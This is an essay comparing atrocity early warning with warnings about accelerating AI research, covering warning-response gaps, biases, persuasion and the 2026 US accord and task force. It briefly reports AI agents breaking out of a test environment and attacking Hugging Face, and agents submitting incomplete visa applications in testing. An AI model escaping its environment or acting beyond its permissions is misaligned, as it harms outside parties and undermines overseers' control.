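# Where comparisons with atrocity early warning break down for warnings about AI acceleration

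## What the two kinds of warning are

Atrocity early warning means forecasting or reporting that a mass killing of civilians may begin or escalate, so that others can act beforehand. People who warn about AI acceleration expect the rate of improvement in AI capabilities to rise markedly because AI systems are taking over the research that produces new ones. Fast but steady progress, which the field has had for some years, does not count as acceleration. Governments have decades of experience with atrocity warnings but very little with warnings about AI, which are newer.

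### Atrocity early warning

UN peacekeepers were present during the genocides in Rwanda and Srebrenica in the 1990s. A new commitment to prevention followed, and the UN, regional organisations, governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have since built up dedicated capacity for it, though not enough to end genocide, according to *Genocide prevention* (Cambridge University Press, 2026). Early warning depends on atrocities developing over time. The UN wrote in 2014 that atrocity crimes "do not happen overnight". Ledbury quotes this line in a University of Ottawa paper and infers that because such crimes take planning and preparation, observers can often find signs of them in advance.

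Some forecasters look for those signs with statistics. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) ranks countries by how likely a new mass killing is to begin in each. Burma/Myanmar, Chad and Sudan head the list for 2025–26. The project, part of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, counts an event as an intrastate mass killing when armed groups in a country, government or otherwise, deliberately kill at least 1,000 noncombatants there within twelve months and target them as members of a group. The ranking uses public and mostly mundane data, such as infant mortality, population size, coup attempts in the past five years, battle deaths, freedom of religion, and whether the country has had a mass killing since 1945.

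On average, one or two countries a year see a new episode of intrastate mass killing, according to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024). This is a base rate, meaning how often an event has occurred among comparable past cases. Although there are few new episodes each year, forecasters can check their forecasts against decades of cases.

Statistical rankings are only part of the field. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* covers projects inside and outside governments, some of which experiment with crowds of forecasters or qualitative assessments. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, adds systems that watch for armed conflict more broadly, such as ACLED, which collects data on conflict events, VIEWS, which forecasts violence, and the African regional mechanism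 CEWARN. Many warnings involve no system, such as an intelligence analyst's memo, a diplomat's cable to her capital, or a report from an NGO worker or journalist that a militia is handing out weapons.

Governments are the main audience, along with the UN, regional bodies, donors and NGOs. In the United States, the Global Fragility Act of 2019, which the Early Warning Project quotes in its handout, tells the President to select priority countries for a strategy on fragile states and lists the museum's ranking among the indicators to use, though selecting a country falls short of acting on the risk there. The available responses range from mediation and diplomatic pressure to peacekeepers. Monnier and colleagues want municipal councils, peace committees and church leaders to do more of the work, because they are close enough to notice trouble early.

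### How a warning fails

Specialists use the term "warning-response gap" when a warning, often an accurate one, is not followed by timely preventive action. Monnier and colleagues find this gap even where warning systems are robust. The Early Warning Project cites the genocide against the Rohingya in Burma and the killing of civilians in South Sudan and Ethiopia as cases where warnings led to too little early action. Woocher (2007), in *Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities*, reported that most analysts already judged warning practice adequate, if imperfect, and looked elsewhere for the causes of failure. Some of those causes are logistical, since a government may have nobody in place to respond quickly. Others are political or stem from how officials treat a risk that is still abstract.

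Failing to warn and ignoring a warning are different faults, and better forecasting fixes only the first. Proctor's (2025) review of *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* in a CIA journal sets out the terms used by the book's editors, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School. In a Type A failure, an intelligence service does not detect a threat and communicate it. In a Type B failure, the service warns but policymakers do not act. The terms are the editors' own, not a CIA finding. The book's sixteen cases include the 2008 financial collapse, the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2022 Pakistan floods as well as attacks, so the distinction also applies to threats without an enemy.

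It does depend on how much persuading a warner has to do. Henry Kissinger reportedly complained, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." Grønning and Stenslie disagree with the idea behind that remark and argue that a warning service's duty to persuade has limits. They treat warning as a joint venture in which the service has to detect and alert, and the decision-maker has to respond.

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warning success is a matter of degree and assesses it on three dimensions: whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the right people in the organisation, and whether those people were receptive. She applies this to British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election and EU warnings before the annexation of Crimea, and finds that performance often varied considerably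 across the dimensions. Her scheme separates failing to see a threat from failing to pass the warning on, which the two types blur. If an analyst sees the danger but a superior does not pass on the memo, the failure is strictly Type A, because the service never communicated the threat, even though somebody inside it knew.

Warnings also differ in how much time they leave. Strategic warning is long-range, broad and often hard to act on, whereas tactical warning is specific about timing and scope. With both, the recipient needs lead time, which is the time between a usable warning and the point after which prevention no longer works. Proctor reads the sixteen cases as generally favouring tactical warning, with one exception. Strategic warnings about hostile business acquisitions had led to a legal framework for stopping them, so when tactical warnings arrived about the sale of Bergen AS to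 a firm with Russian connections, the authorities already had the powers they needed.

### AI acceleration and the intelligence explosion

The strongest form of acceleration that people warn about is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of it fit into months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academics in the field, co-wrote it with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, among others. The paper focuses on software, meaning the data, algorithms and code that go into AI systems. AI systems are improving rapidly at software work, and a company can use an improved system for further research almost at once, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

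The mechanism is a loop with two steps:

1. AI systems get better and faster at AI research and development (R&D), and so enlarge the effective research workforce.
2. The larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

Chan and colleagues have roughly calculated the size of that workforce. They estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by half a million gives the equivalent of twenty million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is two million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ.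 The calculation assumes systems that work at expert level and cost no more to run than today's. It is not a forecast of when such systems will exist.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the feedback loop in AI research may differ from others in technology, such as better chips running better tools for designing chips, because of the share of the work that AI would do. As AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research. At full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

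Several things could slow or stop the loop. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and both are limited. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes take time (a large training run can last three months or more). Economists use a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*, to measure whether added research labour outweighs diminishing returns. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up after full automation if nothing else limits it, though the estimates of *r* rest on limited data.

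So the warning is conditional. Chan and colleagues hold that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible, that AI systems are on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and that the stakes justify preparing now. They do not predict an explosion or give a date for one. They say the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close. An explosion would require at least what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can keep speeding up progress with no growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input.

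The evidence for "getting close" comes largely from the AI companies. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that the share of R&D work they complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the months to August 2026. Anthropic measured these figures itself, and AI could write most of the code without making research much faster. Chan and colleagues also mention that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, still fails debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

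In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think advanced AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. To illustrate this pace, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten, which leaves about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb.

Both academics and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems of their time, are giving the warning. OODA Loop's *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself* covers a post by Marina Favaro of Anthropic in which the company told its own industry to build a "brake pedal". Developers also hold most of the evidence, because a new system often goes first into internal deployment, meaning the company uses it before the public knows about it. A company may therefore know that its research has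 sped up while a government has heard nothing, which is the same problem as the analyst's buried memo on a larger scale.

Chan and colleagues write for policymakers, up to the highest levels of government. They want visibility into how far companies have automated their research, ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and preparations for living with its effects. Because events would move too fast for normal policymaking, they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. If-then commitments follow the same logic. A company or government promises to take a stated measure if a system crosses a stated threshold.

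Governments currently take a narrower approach. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists AI safety institutes that test models before release, duties to report serious incidents, and national risk registers, but objects that most of these measures assume officials can identify and rank threats before they cause harm. That assumption fails under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on which model to use to estimate them. Some people hope instead for a warning shot, a limited harmful or alarming event that reveals the larger danger while there is still time to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is quite plausible no such event will bring an adequate response.

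### The two chains side by side

| | Atrocity early warning | Warning of AI acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Feared event | Armed groups kill at least 1,000 civilians, as members of a group, in one country within a year | AI progress speeds up, at the extreme until years of it take months or less |
| Evidence | Past cases, public data on countries, reports from the ground | Capability trends, developers' internal figures, economic models |
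| Warner | Analysts, diplomats, NGOs, journalists, statistical projects | Academic researchers and frontier developers |
| Recipient | Governments, the UN, regional bodies, donors, NGOs | Governments, and frontier developers themselves |
| Possible response | Mediation, diplomatic pressure, peacekeepers, local peace committees | Reporting duties and audits, limits on the pace of automated research, emergency plans |

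The two kinds of warning are less comparable than they look side by side in a table. For instance, a mass killing is itself the harm, whereas acceleration is a change of speed that could bring medical cures sooner as well as dangers.

Hardly anyone has made this comparison at length. Clarke and Eddy, two veterans of the White House National Security Council, come closest in their book *Warnings*, which includes the rise of ISIS among disasters that someone predicted to no effect and AI among dangers people are warning about now. Each is a single case in a long list that includes Hurricane Katrina and Fukushima. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows its method, "indications and warning", from intelligence work rather than atrocity prevention. People in atrocity prevention have also written about AI, but the Sudikoff Interdisciplinary Seminar on Genocide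 Prevention's *Generative AI, Mass Atrocities, and Atrocity Prevention* (2025) covers generative AI as an aid to early warning and as a source of incitement and misinformation.

The arguments for and against applying lessons from atrocity early warning to AI acceleration therefore have to come from writers on each subject, most of whom considered only one of the dangers. Woocher wrote about genocide and Chan and colleagues about AI research, and neither says whether the comparison holds.

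## The case that the lessons carry over

The argument for carrying the lessons over is that warnings mostly fail because of how recipients respond to them. Officials are busy, have heard warnings before and do not want to act now against a harm that may never come, whether the warning is about a militia or a company that is automating its research. If warnings fail for these reasons, their subject hardly matters, and what people learned from Rwanda should apply to AI.

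Atrocity prevention took much of its thinking about failed warnings from other fields. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, explained inaction over civil war and genocide with findings from psychology and from studies of intelligence analysts, most of them about how people handle risk in general. Lessons from atrocity prevention have also reached other fields. PeaceLab's *Warning about conflicts and pandemics* (2020) drew parallels between the warning-response gap in atrocity prevention and the months before COVID-19 spread, when critics say leaders in the United States and Britain recklessly ignored warnings.

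But warnings can go unanswered for different reasons. An official might never read the memo, or might read it and have good grounds for disagreeing. The lessons carry over only if the causes of failure match, so the causes need comparing one at a time.

### Recognising the signal

Alexander George and Jane Holl, whom Woocher cites for the term "warning-response gap", wrote about crises in distant countries rather than surprise attacks. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), they name three factors, none specific to violence, that affect whether an observer detects a signal: its strength against the background noise, what the observer expects, and what the observer stands to lose by recognising it.

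Warnings about AI acceleration compete with a lot of noise. The companies that issue them also launch products, each supposedly a great advance, and an official without technical staff will struggle to tell a forecast from an advertisement. The AI signals that came through clearly in 2026 were of a different kind, such as a break-in that anyone could understand. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* recounts that over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The start of an acceleration in research might instead look like just a good quarter at one company.

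Past experience can lead people to underestimate mass atrocities and AI acceleration in much the same way. When people estimate a number, they tend to start from one they already know and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Woocher suggests that this may have distorted forecasts about Rwanda. Earlier ethnic massacres there had killed a few thousand people at a time, and an analyst who started from that figure would have predicted far fewer than the 800,000 deaths that occurred in 1994. Similarly, an official who has watched AI improve for several years starts from the expectation that next year will bring about as much progress as last year. Even officials who believe a warning of acceleration will therefore tend to adjust their expectations too little.

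Governments probably have stronger reasons not to recognise the signal when it concerns AI. The White House set up a task force on AI in October 2026 to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) An official with that brief who came to believe that AI research was speeding up dangerously would have to argue for slowing down a technology the government wants to lead in. Governments warned of a massacre abroad seldom want the killers to succeed, though they may have an ally to protect or troops they do not want to send.

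### Reasons to wait

An official may recognise the signal and still do nothing. George and Holl describe a conflict between the warner's principle of "the sooner the better" and the recipient's wish to postpone hard choices. Early warnings would help prevention most because they leave more time and more options, but they are also the easiest to put off because they come when the evidence is thinnest.

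Warnings about AI acceleration raise the same conflict between acting early and waiting for better evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare now, based on evidence they call preliminary. Officials who wait would get better estimates of the returns to research effort and would face no visible consequences this year.

Psychologists explain the preference for waiting as a tendency to risk a greater loss later to avoid a certain one now. Suppose a government can spend $10 billion now to prevent a disaster, or do nothing and face an even chance of losing $30 billion. Doing nothing costs $15 billion on average, but many people will take the gamble because it is the only option that might cost them nothing. Woocher infers from the research that policymakers will tend to treat calls for preventive action the same way. The tendency weakens and can reverse when the probability of loss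 is very small, which is one reason people buy insurance. So warners who call an intelligence explosion likely should expect a different reaction from those who call it a remote possibility.

This reason for not acting applies to AI at least as well as to atrocities. A limit on automated research would reduce companies' revenue and might make a country lose its lead, and those losses would begin at once. It would also delay whatever medical cures faster research might bring, whereas only the killers and their supporters lose any benefit when a massacre does not happen.

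Officials also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. According to Woocher, many people could not imagine the Rwandan genocide or the attacks of September 11, 2001, before they happened, and the difficulty is greatest with events that have no precedent. An intelligence explosion would be such an event. Policymakers may be more prone to this error than analysts because they lack the time to go through the evidence and have to take shortcuts. They are also more affected by events they were personally involved in, which helps explain why a break-in influences them more than a growth curve does.

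The same heuristic misleads warners in the opposite direction. A detailed scenario makes an event seem more likely, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that scenario exercises can lead analysts to give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. People whose job is to look for signs of catastrophe will find catastrophes easy to imagine. Woocher therefore expects warning analysts to overestimate risks and policymakers to resist acting on them. Anyone who cites policymakers' resistance in support of AI warnings also has to accept that the people giving those warnings are prone to overestimate the risks. Writers on AI produce many detailed scenarios, which can encourage this error.

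People also tend to read ambiguous evidence as confirming what they already think. Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control sees the break-ins of 2026 as early examples. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, treats them as a matter of corporate responsibility. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said in a television interview, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Both readings fit the facts, so more such incidents may make both camps more confident in their views.

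Warners also fear false alarms, because raising too many loses them credibility for the next warning. A sensible recipient allows for both false alarms and missed disasters, but people do this badly. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) measured how much the subjects of an experiment would pay for warning signals. Subjects did not lower their price enough as false alarms became more costly when the danger was unlikely, or as misses became more costly when it was likely. Neither their attitude to risk nor their skill with probabilities could fully explain this, and the results fit best with a rule of thumb that treats the two errors as the same.

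The experiment supports the idea that people mishandle warnings whatever the topic. It counts against the idea that they always lean towards inaction, because participants facing an unlikely danger overvalued signals prone to costly false alarms. However, buying a signal in an experiment is a much smaller commitment than restricting an industry.

Some atrocity warnings fail because they never reach the people who could act on them. Woocher describes streamlining the channels as one of two standard remedies, along with more accurate forecasts. This problem hardly applies to the AI companies' own warnings, because the executives of the largest companies already have a channel. They were in the White House in September 2026. Employees who know that research has sped up while their employer keeps quiet about it are in a much weaker position, closer to that of a junior analyst.

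### Warning as persuasion

Most of these explanations put the fault with the recipient. *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (King's College London, 2019) describes how Christoph Meyer, a political scientist, came to doubt that view. He kept reading in coverage of major disasters that people in power had disregarded good early warnings. He wondered why anyone would completely ignore warnings if they were so plentiful, timely and good. He suspected that the literature exaggerated the quality of the warnings and underestimated how hard it is for decision-makers to know whom to believe.

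In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. It may lead the recipient to pay more attention, change their mind about the danger, or mobilise for action. A warner has therefore partly succeeded if a minister believes the warning but does nothing. Ikani also sees success as a matter of degree, but Meyer and colleagues ask what makes the difference. They argue that a small number of factors, including the nature of the conflict, the political context and the relationship between source and recipient, create distinct "paths of persuasion". A desk officer inside a ministry and a foreign correspondent may say the same thing about the same country and be received very differently.

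The book compares three states (the United States, Britain and Germany) and three international organisations (the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe). It examines four conflicts in depth:

- Rwanda in 1994, where the problem is to identify what really counted as a warning at the time, without the benefit of hindsight.
- Darfur from 2003, which the book uses to ask what makes individual officials persuasive.
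- Georgia in 2008, with a comparison of how persuasive warnings were in different EU member states.
- Ukraine in 2013 and 2014, with a focus on warnings inside the EU's own institutions.

The theory already covers more than mass killing, since Georgia and Ukraine, unlike Rwanda and Darfur, were conflicts between states. But all four cases are violent conflicts abroad, and the book contains no test of the theory on a technological danger.

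Its most useful finding for AI is that officials sometimes seemed to ignore warnings that analysts had not stated clearly. The concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, argues that research on conflict prevention has tended to count too many warnings and to exaggerate how persuasive they were. Most analytical reports on politics in foreign countries were not clearly presented as warnings. In others, the warning was heavily hedged, opaquely worded or buried in routine reporting.

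In their paper on AI acceleration, Chan and colleagues address policymakers directly and say what they want from them, which many diplomatic cables don't do. But their title is a question, they give no date, and the event they describe depends on several conditions, so a busy reader could easily treat it as just an interesting possibility. Dropping the qualifications would make the warning more forceful but less accurate. An honest atrocity forecaster has the same difficulty, because a country at the top of a risk list will still probably get through the year without a new mass killing.

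Officials' trust in the source also matters. According to King's College London, Meyer hopes that better communication will make preventive action more likely, and that officials who reject claims from trustworthy and authoritative sources will at least have to answer for it. With AI, some officials dispute that the source is trustworthy. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and is a vice chair of the task force, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". An official who takes that view can understand a company's warning and still discount it because of who sent it, so more evidence from the same company would not help much.

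A warning can also fail to persuade because it arrives before the recipient has any decision to make. Such a warning can still help later. In the case of Bergen Engines, the Norwegian company in Proctor's review, early and general warnings had already led to the law that officials later needed. Early warnings seem easier to accept when the recommended step is modest, as it was there.

### The American response since September 2026

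Those who think the lessons carry over can point to the American government's handling of AI in late 2026. In June, President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine the most capable models before their release. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, thinks he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. The break-ins happened over the summer, and calls for regulation mounted. According to Baker Botts, the administration repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, and Trump spoke instead of "tremendous self-policing".

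On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long. They agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models in training and in use for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and that keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
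2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them if they do not.
3. An outside auditor who assesses the same things independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can still shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

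None of the four layers deals with the speed of AI research. They might catch a model breaking into a website, but the government would not learn from them that a company had automated most of its research, and they would do nothing to slow that research down. The accord addresses only the break-ins that had already happened, not the acceleration people had forecast.

In *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy caution against settling for further study of a threat, or for action out of proportion to the possible catastrophe, according to a review from NDU Press (2017). The administration commissioned such a study on 4 October, when Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. An AFP story had already described a different purpose in its headline, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan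 Chronicle, 2026).

The task force soon did more than study the issue. It adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and told AI companies to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the line "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Clayton said the public wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". He also said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, citing a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, according to MeriTalk. Separately, the FTC opened an investigation into several AI companies.

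By November, officials on the task force were recommending that agencies limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for twelve months, in the hope that companies would report more of them, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Arabic by Shorouk News. A month earlier the same task force had threatened unspecified consequences for companies that did not report. There was reason to try incentives, since OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed break-outs weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, as CNA reported. An emergency line for the United States and China to tell each other of serious AI incidents was still not working in mid-November, two months after officials had discussed it, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

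The accord gained some dates when the administration met the signatories again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January too.

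The warnings of 2026 were followed, in a little over two months, by an accord, a task force, an investigation and a set of deadlines. The record still fits the lessons from atrocity warning in some ways. Officials acted on vivid events that had already occurred, chose measures with few immediate drawbacks, and postponed the harder question of whether to restrain the research itself.

### Did officials miss the warning or reject it?

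The same record is also consistent with officials having understood the warning about acceleration but judged it wrong or less important than other concerns. That would be a disagreement, which governments are entitled to, rather than a failure to receive the warning.

There is a fair amount of evidence that officials have noticed AI's rapid advance and think it is good news. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Clayton wants the government informed at each step but is "not holding people back from making these developments", MeriTalk reported. Ferguson has a theory of why companies might exaggerate the danger. The White House also wants the new name, "super intelligence", to capture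 the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", according to Crowell & Moring.

These remarks don't address the warning itself. An official who had considered and rejected the warning about an intelligence explosion could say that the returns to research effort are too low, that shortages of computing power will stop the loop, or that the danger is real but losing the lead to China would be worse. The remarks about overregulation, moats and holding people back could just as easily have come from someone who had never heard of the feedback loop. They show that officials considered the downsides of regulation, but not what they weighed those downsides against.

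The two readings can also both be true. Someone who prefers an uncertain future loss to a certain present one will feel that they are weighing the two sensibly, and will give sensible-sounding reasons. Officials may also still be making up their minds, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

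People who study atrocities face the same ambiguity. A government that does nothing after a warning of a massacre may have missed the warning, doubted it, or believed it and concluded that intervening would make things worse. The right remedy depends on which it was. If officials missed the warning, clearer writing and better channels help. If they doubted it, they need evidence from a source they trust. If they believed it and still declined to act, the argument has to be about the harm that intervening might cause.

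The persuasion theory carries over to AI better than the list of biases does, because explaining a failed warning by the recipient's biases assumes that the warner was right. That assumption is safe for Rwanda, where the genocide followed, but nobody knows yet whether the people warning of an intelligence explosion are right. Meyer and colleagues' questions about clarity, context and trust make sense either way.

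The task force's report, due in February 2027, may show which reading is correct for the United States. If it discusses automated research and explains why no limits are needed, officials received the warning and disagree with it. If it covers only hacking, liability and competition with China, the warning about acceleration probably never came up for a decision.

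## The case that the comparison misleads

An official who disagrees with a warning about AI acceleration may also object to the comparison with Rwanda. AI research is not a crime, and much of what people know about ignored warnings comes from cases that ended in disaster. Some of the people who have studied the evidence most closely also doubt that the feared acceleration is close.

### A crime and a lawful business

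Mass killings are deliberate. The killers choose victims because they belong to a group, international law forbids such killings, and hardly any government defends them in public. Part of an atrocity analyst's work is therefore to look for signs of intent, such as arms deliveries to a militia or a politician's speeches. A company that automates its research is acting lawfully and hopes to make money, and often to do good. It may still cause a disaster, but an analyst looking for intent to harm people would probably find none.

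Preventing a massacre can cause harm, since peacekeepers may die and sanctions hurt civilians, but unlike slowing AI research, it doesn't give up anything worth having. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to be able to slow AI research, concede that an intelligence explosion could bring benefits forward by years or decades. They mention medical cures and the possibility of assembling materials atom by atom on a large scale. They ask policymakers to weigh the risks against "the costs of delayed progress" and against the danger that governments abuse their new powers. For example, a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except the one it favours.

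Failing to act means something different in the two cases. After a genocide, almost everyone agrees that stopping it would have been right if it had been possible. An official who lets AI research continue may be choosing, perhaps wrongly but not out of indifference, to help people who are ill today rather than guard against a danger that might not exist. Precautions that require greater sacrifices need stronger evidence to justify them.

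The benefit of slowing AI down is also less clear. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argues in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that if an explosion is possible, slower progress only postpones it. Halving the rate of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could bring one about. But a few extra years would be more valuable if governments used them to establish legal and institutional safeguards, which Chan and colleagues point out can take years.

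Defenders of the comparison can accept much of this and still reply that governments supervise many lawful and useful industries because accidents in them would be terrible. Chan and colleagues suggest nuclear power and banking as models for AI, and American nuclear regulators station inspectors at the plants. Preventing acceleration would also mostly delay the benefits, because AI progress at its present pace would eventually help deliver them, though patients who die waiting would never receive them. Some of the feared outcomes do involve a culprit, since people with secret access to the best systems could use them to seize power.

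Atrocity prevention is also less morally simple than the contrast suggests. Governments that condemn genocide still disagree about the means of preventing it, including whether outsiders may enter a country to stop it. A United States Institute of Peace report on preventive diplomacy treats this as a dilemma between two ideas of sovereignty, one that stresses a state's rights and one that stresses its responsibilities. With AI, people also disagree about whether acceleration is bad on balance, and the atrocity lessons offer little help with that. Methods for deterring, isolating and prosecuting killers have no obvious use against a company that hopes to speed up medicine.

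### What a record of disasters leaves out

Researchers who study failed warnings often start from a catastrophe and look for the signs that came before it. Statisticians call this selecting on the outcome, and it makes the signs look more reliable than they were. Suppose 100 countries look unstable and ten go on to have a mass killing. In all ten, the government had moved troops into a restless province beforehand. Someone who studies only those ten will conclude that the troop movements were a clear warning. But if governments also moved troops in 40 of the 90 countries that had no mass killing, a killing followed such movements only one time in five.

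Forecasters who score every country each year are less prone to this mistake, because their data include countries where no atrocities occurred. Case studies of how officials behave are more prone to it. All four conflicts that Meyer and colleagues examined in depth did break out, so even their more careful account of persuasion provides little evidence about false alarms.

Hindsight bias also changes how people read old documents. A cable from early 1994 that listed several possible futures for Rwanda looks like a prediction to someone who knows which one came true. *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), the Rwanda chapter of Meyer and colleagues' book, disputes the common view that there were plenty of early, high-quality warnings and that governments lacked only the will to act on them. The chapter distinguishes indications, such as a report that tension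 is rising, from warnings, which have to tell the recipient that something bad is likely. Most of the sources that other writers cite contained no warning in this sense, and they were more ambiguous than those writers claim.

Even professionals can't agree in advance on what a clear warning would look like. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, describes a meeting at which military officers each named what they considered an unmistakable sign of coming war. Their colleagues disputed every one. After more than 90 minutes, the officers were no closer to agreement and, if anything, held their views more strongly.

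The phrase "missed opportunities", in the title of George and Holl's study, needs similar care. To show that a government missed an opportunity, one has to find a warning in the files and also establish two counterfactual claims, that the government had a workable response and that this response would have prevented the disaster.

The outcome of AI acceleration is not yet known, so nobody can read the warnings of 2026 with hindsight. Comparing them with past atrocity warnings can still introduce hindsight bias. Someone who likens an AI researcher to the people who warned about Rwanda is comparing a forecast that may turn out wrong with a danger that everyone now knows was real, which makes the AI warning look stronger than it is.

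Some research on prevention covers successes as well as failures. Jentleson's *Opportunities Missed, Opportunities Seized* examines ten major cases from after the Cold War, including Macedonia and North Korea as well as Rwanda, to find out what contributed to each outcome. This is better evidence than a list of disasters, but ten prominent crises still reveal little about how often people raise false alarms. Selection can also hide successes, because if a warning leads a government to act and the killing never starts, the warning may later look like a false alarm.

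The Rwanda chapter also faults governments, but it finds that unpersuasive warnings were at least as much of a problem as limited will and ability to respond. It calls for warnings that state more clearly what is likely to happen, why it matters to the recipient and what to do.

### When governments do too much

Studies of ignored warnings leave out warnings that governments took too seriously. A government underreacts when it could have acted earlier or more firmly on what it knew. It overreacts when it responds to an exaggerated threat, or when much cheaper or safer measures would have dealt with a real one.

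In 2009 the World Health Organization correctly judged how far swine flu would probably spread, but it was slow to recognise and communicate that the virus was no more lethal than ordinary flu, and many countries did more than they needed to. In April 2010 a volcano erupted in Iceland, and aviation authorities closed northern European airspace under guidance that aircraft should avoid ash at any concentration. Daily flights fell by more than 80% within three days. The closure disrupted ten million passengers' plans and cost the industry over $1.7 billion.

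In both cases officials were applying lessons or guidance developed for a different situation. Epidemiologists had learned from avian flu to expect a deadly virus and to act early and decisively. The ash guidance was based on the assumption that any risk was too much. Institutions responsible for a single danger are especially likely to make this mistake, because other people bear the harm their precautions cause. A health agency doesn't have to answer for lost trade, and an agency that dealt only with AI catastrophes might think too little about delayed cures.

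Iraq is a more troubling example, because the lesson came from the neighbouring field of humanitarian intervention. Kosovo had persuaded British policymakers that outside forces could remove a regime and that a good aftermath would win over a hostile public. They applied this to Iraq in 2003, and the weapons that were supposed to justify the invasion turned out not to exist. This is a reason to be uneasy about carrying lessons from Rwanda to AI, because people who vividly remember one failure can easily see it again in a situation that only resembles it.

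Misapplied lessons can also make governments do too little. After American investigators caught the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, many experts came to regard jihadist terrorism as a nuisance that was under control. So the danger of over-reaction is not a general argument for waiting. It matters more whether a government can undo its mistake. European authorities soon replaced the blanket flight ban with rules based on volcanic ash levels, but nobody could reverse the invasion of Iraq or the genocide in Rwanda. For AI, this favours measures that governments can tighten or drop as they learn more.

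### Whether a self-sustaining acceleration is under way

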